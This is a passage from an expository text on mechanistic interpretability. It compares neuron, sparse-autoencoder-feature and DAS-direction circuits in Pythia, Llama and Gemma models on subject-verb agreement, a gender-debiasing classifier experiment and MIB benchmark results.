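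Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 features for every coordinate, or 32,768 for each vector of 512. They used prompts adapted from the study by Finlayson and colleagues and scored every feature with integrated gradients. They then kept the highest-scoring features at their normal values and set everything else from layer 2 upwards to its average. To measure how much of the behaviour survived, they used the gap $m$ between the scores of the two verb forms:

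$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the agreement behaviour, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Eliminating the behaviour required removing only a few features, compared with hundreds of neurons. Crowd workers also found the features much easier to interpret.

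The first comparison favours the features, because some of the nodes are error terms. Each error term contains everything the autoencoder failed to capture in a vector, so a single node can hold 512 numbers. Without the error terms for the layer outputs, the circuits performed much worse. The comparison also used coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and layer outputs as its neurons, and there is less reason to expect one of these coordinates to match one concept.

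The features make the mechanism easier to follow. In sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect the subject's number. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and the model uses these to carry the number to the end of the clause, where it chooses the verb. The circuit for subjects followed by a prepositional phrase was similar, while those for simple sentences and for verbs inside a relative clause overlapped with it less. This fits the pattern Finlayson and colleagues found with neurons. However, the circuit Marks and colleagues examined in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this account covers only part of the behaviour.

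### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether they could use features to remove an unwanted influence of gender on a classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

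They found 67 features that influenced the classifier and examined the texts on which each was active. They judged 55 of these features, such as those that promote words associated with women, irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

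| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by inspection | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

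Removing the features nearly eliminated the influence of gender, even though the researchers had selected them without any examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers couldn't select neurons by inspection because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they chose the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender in the balanced data, which does include such examples. Despite this advantage, removing the neurons worked less well than removing the features.

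The comparison doesn't rule out using neurons for this task. Agreement in the same model had required at least 15 times as many neurons as features, so removing 55 neurons is a much weaker intervention than removing 55 features. The researchers also set the neurons to their averages but the features to zero. A fairer test would remove more neurons until profession accuracy began to fall, and would include neurons inside the MLPs. The experiment also concerns a classifier built on the model's activations, so it doesn't show how removing the features would affect the text the model writes.

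### The case for neurons inside the MLPs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They compared MLP neurons with the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, which the model computes by mixing the neurons' values together. Earlier studies had used the output coordinates as the neuron baseline. At similar faithfulness, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The same was true of Gemma 2 2B.

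With integrated gradients as the scoring method, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The autoencoders were trained on the MLPs' outputs and had eight features per coordinate. A better scoring method, RelP, removed this difference in size. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness, and setting those neurons to their averages almost eliminated the behaviour.

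RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's value by a slope, as attribution patching does, but it calculates the slope in a simplified model. This model fixes the attention weights, the factor that rescales the activations, and the nonlinear part of each MLP neuron at their values for the current text. The rest is linear except for the product of two terms in each neuron. An ordinary gradient counts this product twice. If the terms are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but each term times its slope is also 12, for a total of 24. RelP therefore halves the gradient for this product. It needs one backward pass per prompt, while integrated gradients used ten in this study. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

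Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction of them. The same neuron at two words counts as two nodes, and the count excludes the attention heads that move information between words. The feature count also excludes attention, so the comparison with features is still fair in that respect.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the MLP neurons do well because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. They also found that a few MLP neurons had much larger scores than the rest, so it takes fewer top-ranked neurons to reach the same total. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term, since they are part of the model.

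A small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the highest-scoring neuron at the last word before the verb is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Other neurons are easier to interpret, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The result weakens the argument that neuron circuits must be large, but not the argument that features are easier to understand.

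### Comparing them on the same activations

The most direct comparison of neurons, learned directions and autoencoder features comes from tasks other than gender and agreement. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested whether each could isolate one piece of information in a model's activations. They used learned masks to select the neurons and the autoencoder features, and DAS to learn directions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are the percentages of tests in which the model gave the predicted answer after the swap, averaged over its layers:

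| Information | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a list | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Digit carried in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best, and neurons did better than autoencoder features in every row. The tests with cities also measure unwanted changes. In half of them, the question is about an attribute other than the one changed, so changing a city's continent should not change its language. This is the same problem as changing gender without changing formality. On the city tests, the learned directions beat the neurons by 5 to 7 percentage points. The gap was larger for the position of the right answer, where DAS reached 91% in its best layer, compared with 73% for neurons.

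These neurons were coordinates of the layer outputs, where the case for individual neurons is weakest, yet they beat the autoencoder features. One reason may be that the autoencoders learned their directions without any information about the tasks. A feature that helps reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text may not match the distinction a researcher wants to change. DAS learns its directions for that distinction, so it is less surprising that it beat both the neurons and the features.

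The choice of method therefore depends partly on where researchers intervene. In layer outputs, a concept can lie along any direction, and learned directions work best. Inside an MLP, small sets of neurons work well, while a search over directions can exploit thousands of disconnected ones. None of these studies compares MLP neurons with DAS on gender or agreement, so they don't show which would isolate those concepts better.

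Straight directions may not be the best choice either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that can combine neurons nonlinearly. For example, if two neurons' values always lie on a circle, a concept could correspond to the angle, which no single straight direction can isolate. But nonlinear methods are even more flexible than DAS, so it is even more important to test them with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give".
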